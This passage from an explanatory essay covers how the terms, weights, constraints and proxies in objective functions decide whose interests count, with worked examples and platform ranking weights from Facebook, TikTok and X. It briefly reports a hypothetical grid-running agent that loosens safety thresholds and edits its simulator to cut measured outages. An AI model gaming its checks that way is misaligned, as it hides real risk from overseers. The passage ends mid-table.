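# How the choice of terms in deployed objective functions decides whose interests count

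## What is an objective function, and what does it mean to leave something out of it?

An objective function is a formula that scores every available option so that a person or computer can pick the best one. The method is older than machine learning. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum recount in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) that during the Second World War, mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union began looking for the best large-scale plans within a limited budget, for both wood production and air forces. Today similar formulas order social media feeds, steer self-driving cars and rank patients for care and donated organs. The score depends only on the quantities the formula's designers chose to include. Something that matters a great deal to the people affected may be left out, and then it influences the outcome only by accident.

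The most common form is a weighted sum:

score = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wn·fn

Each f is a term, a quantity the system can calculate for every option, such as minutes or liters. Each w is a weight, the number that sets how much one unit of that term counts relative to the others. When a lower score is better, engineers call the function a cost function, but the arithmetic is the same.

A sum of terms restricts a designer less than it may seem to, because each term can itself be a non-linear function, as *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out. A designer may, for example, square a quantity or count it only after ten at night. The same paper notes that once the terms are chosen, the weights specify the whole function. Someone who later adjusts the weights can therefore trade the included quantities against each other in any proportion,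 but cannot make the function count a quantity that was left out.

### A delivery route, scored twice

Suppose a delivery service sends a van across a town before dawn and can choose among three routes. Its planning software uses a cost function with two terms, driving time at one point per minute and fuel at five points per liter. The weights set an exchange rate between time and fuel, so the service will accept up to five extra minutes of driving to save a liter.

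| Route | Minutes | Liters | Homes passed | Cost from time and fuel | Cost with noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back streets | 30 | 4.0 | 120 | 50 | 62 |
| Mixed route | 33 | 3.6 | 95 | 51 | 60.5 |
| Ring road | 38 | 3.0 | 20 | 53 | 55 |

When the formula counts only time and fuel, the back streets score 50 points, three better than the ring road, so the van drives past 120 homes. The formula has no term for sleep, so this happens without anyone at the service having decided that sleep was worth less than three points.

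Now the service adds a term for noise, measured as the number of homes the van passes, with a weight of 0.1, so that passing ten homes counts as much as one minute. The ring road now ranks first with 55 points and the back streets drop from first place to last, although the streets, the van and the traffic have not changed.

Adding the term with a very small weight would not have changed the route. At 0.02 per home, the back streets still have the lowest score, at 52.4 points against 53.4 for the ring road. The ring road scores lower than the back streets only once the weight passes 0.03.

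### Five design choices

Choosing the terms and choosing their weights are separate decisions, as the noise term shows. People easily confuse these with three other decisions designers make: what to treat as a constraint, which proxy to use for each term, and which predictors to feed into a forecast.

A constraint is a limit that no option may break, whatever its score. Suppose the service never adds the noise term, and the town instead forbids vans from passing more than 100 homes before dawn. This rules out the back streets, so the mixed route wins at 51 points, with 95 homes. No weight on noise could have produced that result, because the back streets score best below 0.03 and the ring road scores best above it. Laufer and colleagues note that the best-scoring solution generally tends to "bump up against" a constraint, and that the constraint gives no reason to prefer one option over another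 among those that satisfy it. Here, waking 95 households and waking 20 are both within the limit, so the difference between them doesn't affect the choice of route.

The same value can often be written as either the objective or a constraint. Laufer and colleagues imagine a city that hires private companies to run its transport. The companies maximize profit, subject to a contract that requires some service to low-income neighborhoods. A public agency might instead maximize access, subject to a budget. Both arrangements include access and money, but they can lead to very different levels of service across neighborhoods.

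A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers use in place of the one that matters. "Homes passed" is a proxy for disturbed sleep, and even fuel usually needs one. In another of Laufer and colleagues' examples, a logistics company may assume that each truck has a fixed average mileage per gallon and calculate fuel from distance, which ignores speed, traffic lights and the grade of the fuel. This would probably underestimate the fuel used on stop-and-start back streets, so a designer can choose the right term and still measure the wrong thing. Social scientists use the term validity for how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture, and Coston and Kawakami (2022) apply the concept to predictive software in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*.

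The driving time isn't known before the van leaves, so the software has to forecast it from predictors, perhaps the hour, the weather and any roadworks. Rain raises the forecast and so counts against a route, but reducing rain is not part of the objective. The number of homes along a route could also be a predictor, since streets with many homes tend to have many parked cars and slower traffic. A service could use that number every morning in this way and still give no weight to anybody's sleep.

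### Two meanings of "feature"

Technical writers use the word "feature" for both terms and predictors. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which covers methods that work out a goal from observed behavior, describes the goal as a weighted sum of "feature functions." *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), on robots that learn what people want, uses the word the same way, so in both papers features are terms. But Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a feature as an input variable to a machine learning model, which makes it a predictor.

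The word "weight" has two uses because a simple predictive model, like a weighted objective function, multiplies a list of numbers by weights and adds up the results. The model's weights come from fitting past data and reflect how much each input helps the forecast, but a weight in an objective function expresses how much the quantity is supposed to count.

In the notes published with the code for its recommended feed, the social network X (2026) lists fifteen user actions, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, and gives the final score as the sum of each action's predicted probability times a weight. X also writes there that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature," which even a careful reader could take to mean that people at X no longer choose what the ranking counts. X removed hand-made predictors but kept the list of terms, which are the subject here.

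### When a forecast becomes the objective

Some systems forecast an outcome for each person, and an institution then ranks people by the forecast. The outcome that the model learns to forecast is its target variable. Ranking people by the forecast turns that variable into an objective, even though the system seems to have no objective function of this sort.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, explain the mechanism with the example of a police department that wants hiring software. One program, the "trainer," uses records of past officers to produce a second, the "screener," which predicts an outcome for each new applicant. A hiring manager might ask for "good workers," but the people who build the trainer have to choose an outcome that the records contain. Some past officers made many arrests, and others were good at building rapport with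 the community. If the builders choose arrests, applicants who are likely to make many arrests rank highest, and over time the department fills up with such officers.

The trainer optimizes only for accurate forecasts. The department introduces a different objective when it uses those forecasts to hire. If it has ten posts and hires the ten applicants with the highest forecasts, it gets the same result as if it had compared every possible group of ten and chosen the one with the largest total of predicted arrests. Arrests are then the only term in its objective function, even if nobody in the department ever wrote one down. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that an employer may also combine several outcomes into a "productivity index," which brings back the weighted sum, with its terms and weights.

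More data about the applicants does not fix a badly chosen target. The trainer keeps a predictor only if it helps to forecast the outcome. It would drop left-handedness if that had no connection with performance, and it might keep a college degree. A record of an applicant's rapport with the community would therefore affect the ranking only by helping to predict future arrests. If officers with good rapport tended to make fewer arrests, adding that record would lower the ranking of applicants with good rapport.

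The choice of predictors can also harm people. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that records which high school each applicant attended but not the applicant's grades. Minority students in the United States attend weaker schools on average, and without grades the software cannot identify those who did well despite this. These applicants need the firm to collect better information about the same outcome, whereas the officer who is good at rapport needs a different outcome to be chosen.

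### Three ways to be missing

In cost-benefit analysis, economists add up the gains and losses a project would cause. A person has standing if her gains and losses are included in the sum. In *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* (1986), Whittington and MacRae criticized analysts for paying too little attention to whose benefits they counted. In *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis* (2018), Zerbe compares this kind of standing with the standing a person needs to bring a suit in court.

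The service's first formula did not count the interests of the people asleep on the back streets. A formula can leave out an interest like theirs in three ways: it can have no term for it, give its term a weight of zero, or use a proxy that measures it badly for some of the people concerned.

An interest is fully omitted from an objective function when it has no term and no constraint protects it. The search for a better score may then sacrifice that interest for a trivial gain elsewhere. A term with a weight of zero gives the same scores as no term at all. Google's glossary describes a predictor's feature with a weight of 0 as "effectively removed from the model," and the same arithmetic applies to terms. But a zero weight is easier to fix, because an engineer only has to change one number. To add a missing term, somebody has to notice the interest, find a way to measure it for every option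 and build that measurement into the system.

The difference between leaving a term out and giving it a weight of zero is greatest in machines that learn their weights from people. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot that carries cups. Its user wants the cups closer to the table and pushes the arm down, but the robot's objective has no term for distance to the table. If that term had been present with a weight of zero, the push could have raised the weight. Without it, a standard learning method wrongly adjusts the weights of terms the robot does have. In a more worrying example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a woman pushes the robot because she wants it to stay farther away from her, but its objective has no term for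 distance from humans.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to have the robot estimate how well it can explain the push. Their model gives a human action a probability proportional to e^(−βC), where C is the action's cost under a candidate objective, so lower-cost actions are more probable. The person's actions look random to the robot when β is zero and perfectly chosen when β is very large. If β comes out low for every candidate objective, the robot has reason to conclude that none of them fits, and it learns little from the push. An engineer could infer from this that the list has a gap, but not what is missing. The researchers concede that the check can fail, because a wrong objective sometimes explains a person's behavior fairly well and the robot then treats the rest as noise. More recent work still depends on a list. *Asking Smarter Questions* allows the features to come from a designer,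 from learning or from a language model, but assumes that the robot starts with a set of candidates.

A missing term also leaves little evidence of how it came to be missing. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimizes the cost of its textiles and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The designer may never have thought about conditions at the factory, or may have known and kept quiet. The formula is the same in both cases, so an investigator would need other evidence to tell carelessness from intent. A weight of zero that a designer typed in is at least a sign that somebody considered the quantity.

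A bad proxy is the hardest of the three to see, because anyone who checks the formula will find a term for the interest, with a reasonable weight. Laufer and colleagues separate imprecise measures, whose errors are random, from biased ones, whose errors fall consistently on particular people. Suppose the delivery service counts homes using a register of buildings, and one of the 20 "homes" on the ring road is a block of 150 apartments. The true count is 169. With the noise weight at 0.1, the ring road should score 69.9 points and lose to the mixed route, which scores 60.5. But the software scores the ring road at 55 and keeps sending the van past the apartment block.

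## What happens to an interest that has no term?

The delivery service's first formula had no term for sleep, so the routing software would send the van past any number of bedrooms every day if that saved half a liter of fuel. A neighbor who does not care whether you sleep is fairly harmless by comparison, because he may wake you now and then but gains nothing by it. Noise does not affect a route's score in the formula, and a system that searches hard for savings tends to sacrifice whatever its formula leaves out.

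### A model with a shared limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a machine acts for a person whose welfare rises with each of several attributes of the world. All the attributes draw on a common resource, so past some point she can have more of one only by giving up some of another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

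The person cannot write down everything she cares about, so she gives the machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes. Writers in this field call the whole incomplete objective a "proxy," a wider use of the word than the one above. The machine then changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, until the objective approaches its highest reachable value. The model includes no other assumptions about how the machine works.

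Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is their sum. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the imagined designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. Welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also tried every other pair, and each eventually left welfare lower than at the start.

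### Three groups and twelve units

A smaller example shows why. Three groups share 12 units of some resource, perhaps hours of a nurse's time, and welfare is

√x1 + √x2 + √x3, with x1 + x2 + x3 = 12.

The first and second groups start with two hours each, and the third starts with eight. The objective counts only √x1 + √x2 and omits the third group. Because of the square roots, each additional hour helps a group less than the previous hour did.

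| Hours (x1, x2, x3) | Objective | Welfare | Third group's part of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 2.83 |
| 3, 3, 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 | 2.45 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 | 1.41 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 0 |

At first, taking hours from the third group raises welfare because the other two groups need them more. Welfare peaks when all three groups have four hours. After that, each hour taken harms the third group more than it helps the others, but the objective has no term that measures this harm, so its value keeps rising through the last row.

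Anyone who tests such a system early will probably like the results. Total welfare stays above its starting level until the third group is down to about 0.9 hours, by which time the system has made almost nine tenths of the whole transfer. A pilot project that stopped before that point would correctly report a gain in total welfare.

The last column shows that the third group loses from the first step, including on steps that raise the total. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, all the attributes matter to one person, whose gains on some can outweigh losses on others. They leave combining several people's preferences to later work. If the attributes belong to different people, an evaluation of total welfare can show an improvement while the people with no term are already worse off.

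### The two theorems

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its floor. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its floor. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the objective, which would improve the score, so the process would not have settled. This is why the third group ends up with zero hours.

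An attribute at its floor is not always a disaster, and according to the paper, such an end state may even be the best available. The paper's second theorem gives conditions under which the end state is arbitrarily bad. It concerns the set of feasible states with at least a given level of welfare. This set must be compact for every level, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. If so, optimizing any objective that omits an attribute eventually lowers welfare to any given level, provided that the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for some incomplete objective.

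The proof starts from the acceptable states, meaning the feasible states at or above the chosen level. Compactness ensures that one of them has the highest objective score. Shifting a little from an omitted attribute to a named one in that state raises the score further, so the new state cannot be acceptable. A machine that keeps raising its score must eventually pass the highest score of any acceptable state, and every state after that is unacceptable. The floor has to be low because otherwise the omitted attribute might already be at it, with nothing left to take.

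Square roots do not meet the condition, since welfare made of square roots cannot fall below zero. A formula that does meet it is

welfare = −(e^(−x1) + e^(−x2) + e^(−x3)),

again with 12 units in all, where an attribute may now go negative, as a bank balance can. The best split is still four units each, with welfare of about −0.05. If the objective omits x3 and the floor is 0, welfare ends near −1. With a floor of −5 it ends near −148, and with a floor of −10 near −22,000.

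In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) examines when maximizing an incomplete objective does harm. He finds the compactness condition too weak because the harm depends on the floors, and real floors may not be low. In his example, value is happiness plus beauty, but the objective counts only happiness. Starting from two units of each, the process ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, slightly better than the initial total of 4. Starting from three units of each, the same end point is a clear loss. He also finds the condition too strong because it excludes any measure of welfare with a lowest possible value, and he argues that optimization can surely go wrong even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The table above shows such a case.

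So the first theorem is the more reliable guide for practice. It establishes where an omitted interest ends up if the system optimizes fully, but not how quickly it gets there, and someone still has to find out how bad that outcome is.

### Remedies, and who applies them

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose one remedy in which the machine holds every unnamed attribute constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. In the example with three groups, however, this freezes the third group at eight hours and leaves four for the other two groups. They already split those four hours in the best way, so welfare stays at 5.66. The machine would also have to avoid disturbing what they call a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes."

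The other remedy is regular supervision, in which the person checks the state of the world at fixed intervals and changes the objective, leaves it alone or switches the machine off. Without further assumptions, the safest policy is to switch it off at once, because the machine might destroy a great deal of an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain in a named one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" machine, which takes from unnamed attributes only what the named ones can use. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the welfare that a small increase adds, divided by the resource it uses. If the person names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small steps that raise the objective also raise welfare. In the example, she would name the first two groups at the start and intervene at four hours each, when all three sensitivities are equal.

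Combining both remedies reaches the best state under the paper's assumptions. At each step the person names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine leaves the rest unchanged. From (2, 2, 8), it might first trade between groups one and three to reach (5, 2, 5), then between one and two to reach (3.5, 3.5, 5), and continue toward four hours each. The first two trades raise welfare from 5.66 to 5.89 and then to 5.98.

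All of this depends on a supervisor who can tell what an attribute with no term in the objective is currently worth, and who wants to protect it. In the model, she wants to protect it because she bears the loss herself. The manager of a delivery service may live across town from the people it affects, and so may not share their loss.

### What newer theory adds

The rise and fall in the table also appears in a much more abstract setting. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a system that optimizes hard with one that has learned nothing about its surroundings. The ignorant system is useless but does little damage. The paper proves a result it calls Goldilocks' Law, which says that however little information the designer supplies about what matters, some objective specified with that much information, optimized to some limited degree,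 beats the best ignorant behavior. Under the paper's conditions, a very capable system with the same limited information does far worse than the ignorant one. The paper's example is a software agent that runs a power grid and scores well when there are few outages and the code passes its simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then it edits the simulator. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

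Marklund and colleagues also estimate how much information a safe objective would need. Their lower bound grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer would have to list. The designer needs to list more than one because any particular outcome may turn out to be unattainable. For the software agent, they suggest terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. The main proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. This is a severe assumption, since someone who learns that people dislike being woken on Mondays has learned something about Tuesdays. A second version of the theorem lets the system generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement probably stays out of reach.

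Goldilocks' Law establishes that a good stopping point exists, but it does not help a designer find that peak. A designer who can measure only the objective score would see the score rise both before and after the peak.

Adding the missing term may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to objectives that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. For any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, however little people value that state, there is an objective that rises with every attribute and still leads there. In the example with three groups, the objective 1.1·x1 + x2 + x3 counts everyone but gives all 12 hours to the first group. Welfare is then 3.46, which is lower than the 4.90 that came from omitting the third group.

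Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that such objectives exist, not that they are likely. The result also depends heavily on which combinations of attributes are possible. Still, including a term for everyone is not enough, because the designer also has to get the weights and the shapes of the terms about right.

### When leaving something out does little harm

Most things have no term in most objective functions, and most of them come to no harm. The delivery service has no term for exhaust fumes, but a van that burns less fuel produces less exhaust, so the fuel term also protects the air. An omitted interest is fairly safe as long as it moves with an included term, but the two have to keep moving together across all the options the system can reach, including options nobody had tried when the designer noticed the connection. Neth describes a university department that counts publications.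 Good research and publications rise together until people learn to publish many variations of the same paper.

An interest is also fairly safe if it shares no resource with anything the objective counts. The theorems depend on a shared limit, because the system lowers an unnamed attribute only when doing so frees something it can use. Without that shared limit, harming the interest doesn't improve the system's score, but neither does helping it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on language models, divides the true reward into the part used in training and a missing part. A system can score perfectly in training and still fall short of the true goal if it passes up an action that is among the best for the trained part and would also improve the missing part. If two routes take the same time and fuel but one passes fewer homes, the delivery service's software may choose either.

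Constraints offer stronger protection if somebody sets them at the right level. In the example with three groups, a rule guaranteeing the third group at least three hours leads to an allocation of (4.5, 4.5, 3) and welfare of 5.97, nearly the maximum. A rule guaranteeing it only half an hour leads to welfare of 5.50, below the starting point.

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that some interests should be constraints from the start. A weighted sum lets a gain in one term make up for a loss in any other, and they think an AI assistant's helpfulness should never make up for a breach of someone's privacy. They also want the AI system to determine whose interests count in each situation before it optimizes, since an answer can satisfy the user while harming people who are not present.

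The protection may also come from an institution outside the system. The shirt company that Laufer and colleagues imagined could safely leave working conditions out of its formula if inspectors reliably closed dangerous factories. A designer who relies on inspectors is making a claim about them that others can check.

Omitting an interest can also hurt a person without lowering total value. In another of Neth's examples, there are five units to divide between two features. The second feature is worth twice as much per unit as the first, and the objective counts only the second. Putting all five units into the second maximizes both the objective and true value, so by that standard the omission does no harm. But if each feature were the well-being of a different person, the person the objective left out would get nothing.

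### Why learning the weights does not help

Many designers now fit weights to people's choices instead of setting them by hand. Fitting them to more data does not add a term for the third group. Suppose the learned objective is w1·√x1 + w2·√x2, and people say they prefer (4, 4, 4) to (6, 6, 0). With any positive weights, the formula ranks (6, 6, 0) higher. The learner can match the stated preference only by making at least one weight negative, as if people disliked helping one of the first two groups. Otherwise, it must treat the preference as noise. The household robot with no term for distance to the table had the same problem.

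Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how missing features affect a robot that takes orders. Their robot infers from a person's orders how much weight the person gives each feature, then does whatever scores best on that estimate, even if that means disobeying. This improves on plain obedience when the robot's list of features is right and the person sometimes makes mistakes. But the robot can follow an order only if some set of weights would make that order the best choice, so it treats an order that makes sense only because of a missing feature as a mistake and overrides it. In their analysis, robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, while robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than a robot that always obeys. A designer who is unsure which features matter is therefore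 safer including too many than too few.

Milli and colleagues also found a warning sign that a term is missing. A robot that picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable should nearly always obey the first order it gets. If it refuses, its list probably lacks a term. Like Bobu and colleagues' check, this doesn't identify what is missing.

Newer systems often learn the objective with a neural network, which has no fixed list of terms and can in principle pick up an interest that no designer named. It can do so only if the options people choose between affect that interest differently, and if the people choosing know about it and care. But *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of human behavior can produce large errors in the inferred reward, though it also reports that better models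 of people lead to better inferences. The paper adds that learning a reward does not settle whose reward to learn. The people on the back streets, for example, would affect the weights only if somebody had asked them.

### Doubt at the desk, certainty in the formula

Designers often leave an interest out because they are unsure whether it matters or whether they could measure it. Leaving it out gives it zero weight, though it can feel like suspending judgment. Suppose a designer thinks there is some probability p that the third group's interest counts as much as the others', and otherwise not at all. The sensible objective to maximize is then √x1 + √x2 + p·√x3.

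| Probability that the interest counts | Best split of 12 hours | Welfare if it counts | Welfare if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 10% | 5.97, 5.97, 0.06 | 5.13 | 4.89 |
| 50% | 5.33, 5.33, 1.33 | 5.77 | 4.62 |
| 100% | 4, 4, 4 | 6.00 | 4.00 |

The formula with no third term gives the split in the top row, which is right only if the designer is certain that the interest does not count. A designer who sees even a 10 percent chance that it does should give the group a few minutes. Doing so loses about 0.01 if the interest does not count and gains about 0.23 if it does. The square root exaggerates the value of the first few minutes, and with other formulas a small chance might not justify giving the group any time, but the designer would have worked that out rather than assumed it.

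The certainty also prevents later correction. Milli and colleagues show that their ideal robot eventually learns the right weights if it initially gives them some probability. Leaving out a term amounts to giving every nonzero weight a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) develops the opposite approach, in which a machine considers several candidate objectives and plans so that it could still do well by whichever proves correct. Spreading probability widely enough over the candidates preserves the machine's ability to serve features it is unsure about and makes it easier to learn the true objective by asking questions. This matters most where a loss is permanent. A road planner who gives some probability to the value of an old wood has a reason to build the other stretches first and find out, which a planner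 whose formula has no term for the wood would lack. The method requires someone to have thought of the wood, since a machine can spread its probability only over the candidates it has.

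## What do social media ranking scores count, and who set the points?

YouTube at first favored videos that many people clicked on, which rewarded titles that oversold the video. In 2012 it switched to watch time, so a video also had to keep people watching. But people watch plenty of things they don't value, and YouTube later began surveying viewers about how satisfied they were. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) add in *Choosing the Right Weights* that YouTube came to rely less on views and more on likes and dislikes, again to curb clickbait. Each change gave YouTube a different proxy for roughly the same thing, whether a video was worth watching.

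Large platforms now usually predict several actions and add them up. According to a leaked document that Milli, Pierson and Garg quote, TikTok scores each video for each viewer as

score = P(like)·w_like + P(comment)·w_comment + E[playtime]·w_playtime + P(play)·w_play

P is the predicted probability that this viewer takes the action, and E[playtime] is the viewer's expected watch time. The predictions come from machine learning, but employees normally choose the weights, based on user surveys, their own judgment and A/B tests, which show different versions of the feed to different users. The predicted actions can also be negative. On Instagram's Explore page, they include tapping "Not Interested," according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*.

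### Facebook's point system

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its News Feed to help people interact more with friends and family, a goal the company called "meaningful social interactions," or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz described the change in a 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal company documents. Publicly, Zuckerberg cited research showing that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than talking to others, and he said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

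The documents show that staff had a second motive, the fear that users would eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams that studied the decline "never really figured out why," although they suspected that professionally made content, especially video, was part of the problem.

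Facebook's answer was a formula that gave each interaction a number of points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or an RSVP to an event | 30 |

According to the documents, Facebook staff gave comments and emoji more points than likes because they considered them more meaningful. A comment got the same points whether it was kind or furious. Facebook then multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the two people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

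A post by the online publisher BuzzFeed, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying," drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. In many of the comments, people attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant and no share included text, the post earned 545,000 points before the multipliers, as many as 545,000 likes would have earned. About 88 percent of those points came from comments.

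The change worked fairly well by the company's own measures. Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but in tests in August 2018, comments were declining more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

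### Complaints from outside and warnings from inside

In the fall of 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the new ranking wasn't rewarding meaningful interactions. He wrote that divisive posts, junk science and gross images did well, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching people. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously and wrote in a memo that their approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

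Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative, and attributed the shift to the algorithm change. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works." Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

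These are the parties' own accounts, and a party has reasons to blame Facebook for its tone. Outside measurements are also hard to interpret. An analytics firm found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society rose 43 percent over 15 months, but that period followed the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, and the clashes would have made people angrier under any ranking formula. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Still, the accounts from parties and publishers agree with each other and with Facebook's researchers, who found in the company's data that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

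Facebook's staff proposed several fixes, including one to "downstream MSI," a part of the formula that raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. Zuckerberg was open to a test, but she told colleagues that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

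Under that condition, Facebook judged corrections to MSI by their effect on MSI. Staff could protect something the formula left out, such as the accuracy of what people read, only if doing so lowered MSI by almost nothing. In 2021, however, Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said the company had concluded that for sensitive topics the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

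### The angry reaction

The five-point interactions included emoji reactions such as "love," "sad," "wow" and "angry." Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took one more step than tapping "like," so the post must have made a stronger impression. That may well be true, but the impression could be a bad one, and Zuckerberg had acknowledged that people could use the reactions to show dislike.

Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reports that an employee asked early on whether the extra weight would put more controversial posts in the feed. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

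Facebook could also demote a post after scoring it, for instance by cutting its score in half. But some posts scored as high as a billion, and half of that still put them at the top of the feed. One employee called it a "scary thought" that the demotions for civic content weren't working.

Facebook eventually set the weight on the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. So for years the company had apparently gained no activity from counting anger in a post's favor. Facebook could fix this easily because the angry reaction, unlike a post's accuracy, already had its own term in the score.

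### Twitter's weights and X's

Twitter, now X, published its ranking weights in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called this the first time a major platform had released its engagement formula. Twitter adjusted the weights often and stored them separately from the code it released, so it had to publish them in another file.

X later replaced much of the older system with a single large model. It released new code in January 2026, but how X weighed content remained unclear, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. X published the weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), gives the fullest list, and JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and the trade site Social Media Today give the same main figures. The 2023 figures below come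 from the lists in PostEverywhere and Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm*, two guides for people who want more reach. A dash means these lists show no such term.

| Predicted action of the viewer | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 | – |
| Quote the post, or send it by direct message | – | 5 |
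| Copy the link to share it | – | 20 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 | – |
| Open the conversation and like or reply | 11 | – |
| Open the conversation and stay two minutes | 10 | – |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 | – |
| Each second spent viewing the post | – | 0.004 |
| Tap "not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −74 | −58.8 |
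| Block the author | −74 | −31.2 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 |

In 2023 a single term of −74 covered requests to see less, mutes and blocks. By 2026 each had its own term.

Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since multiplying every weight by ten would leave the order unchanged. A like had a weight of 0.5 in both 2023 and 2026. A reply was worth 27 likes in 2023 and 10 in 2026, while a report cancelled out 738 likes in 2023 and 468 in 2026. These comparisons are rough because X had also changed the models that make the predictions.

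One addition is viewing time. In 2023, Narayanan had welcomed its apparent absence, arguing that rewarding involuntary attention fills a feed with trashy posts that people can't help staring at.

According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said engineers would consider code changes proposed by outsiders, so that the algorithm could be "by the public." X would still decide which proposals to accept. Several Slashdot readers objected that nobody outside the company can check whether X runs the code it publishes. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X did not publish the systems that use Grok, its AI model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, because it feared spammers would exploit them.

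### Scoring two posts

Suppose a viewer on X follows two people who don't follow her back. One is a reporter whose post explains the new bus timetable, and the other is a man whose post mocks a local café owner by name. The percentages below are invented, and the example leaves out actions such as reposts by assuming they are equally likely for both posts.

| Action | Weight | Chance, bus post | Points | Chance, café post | Points |
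|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
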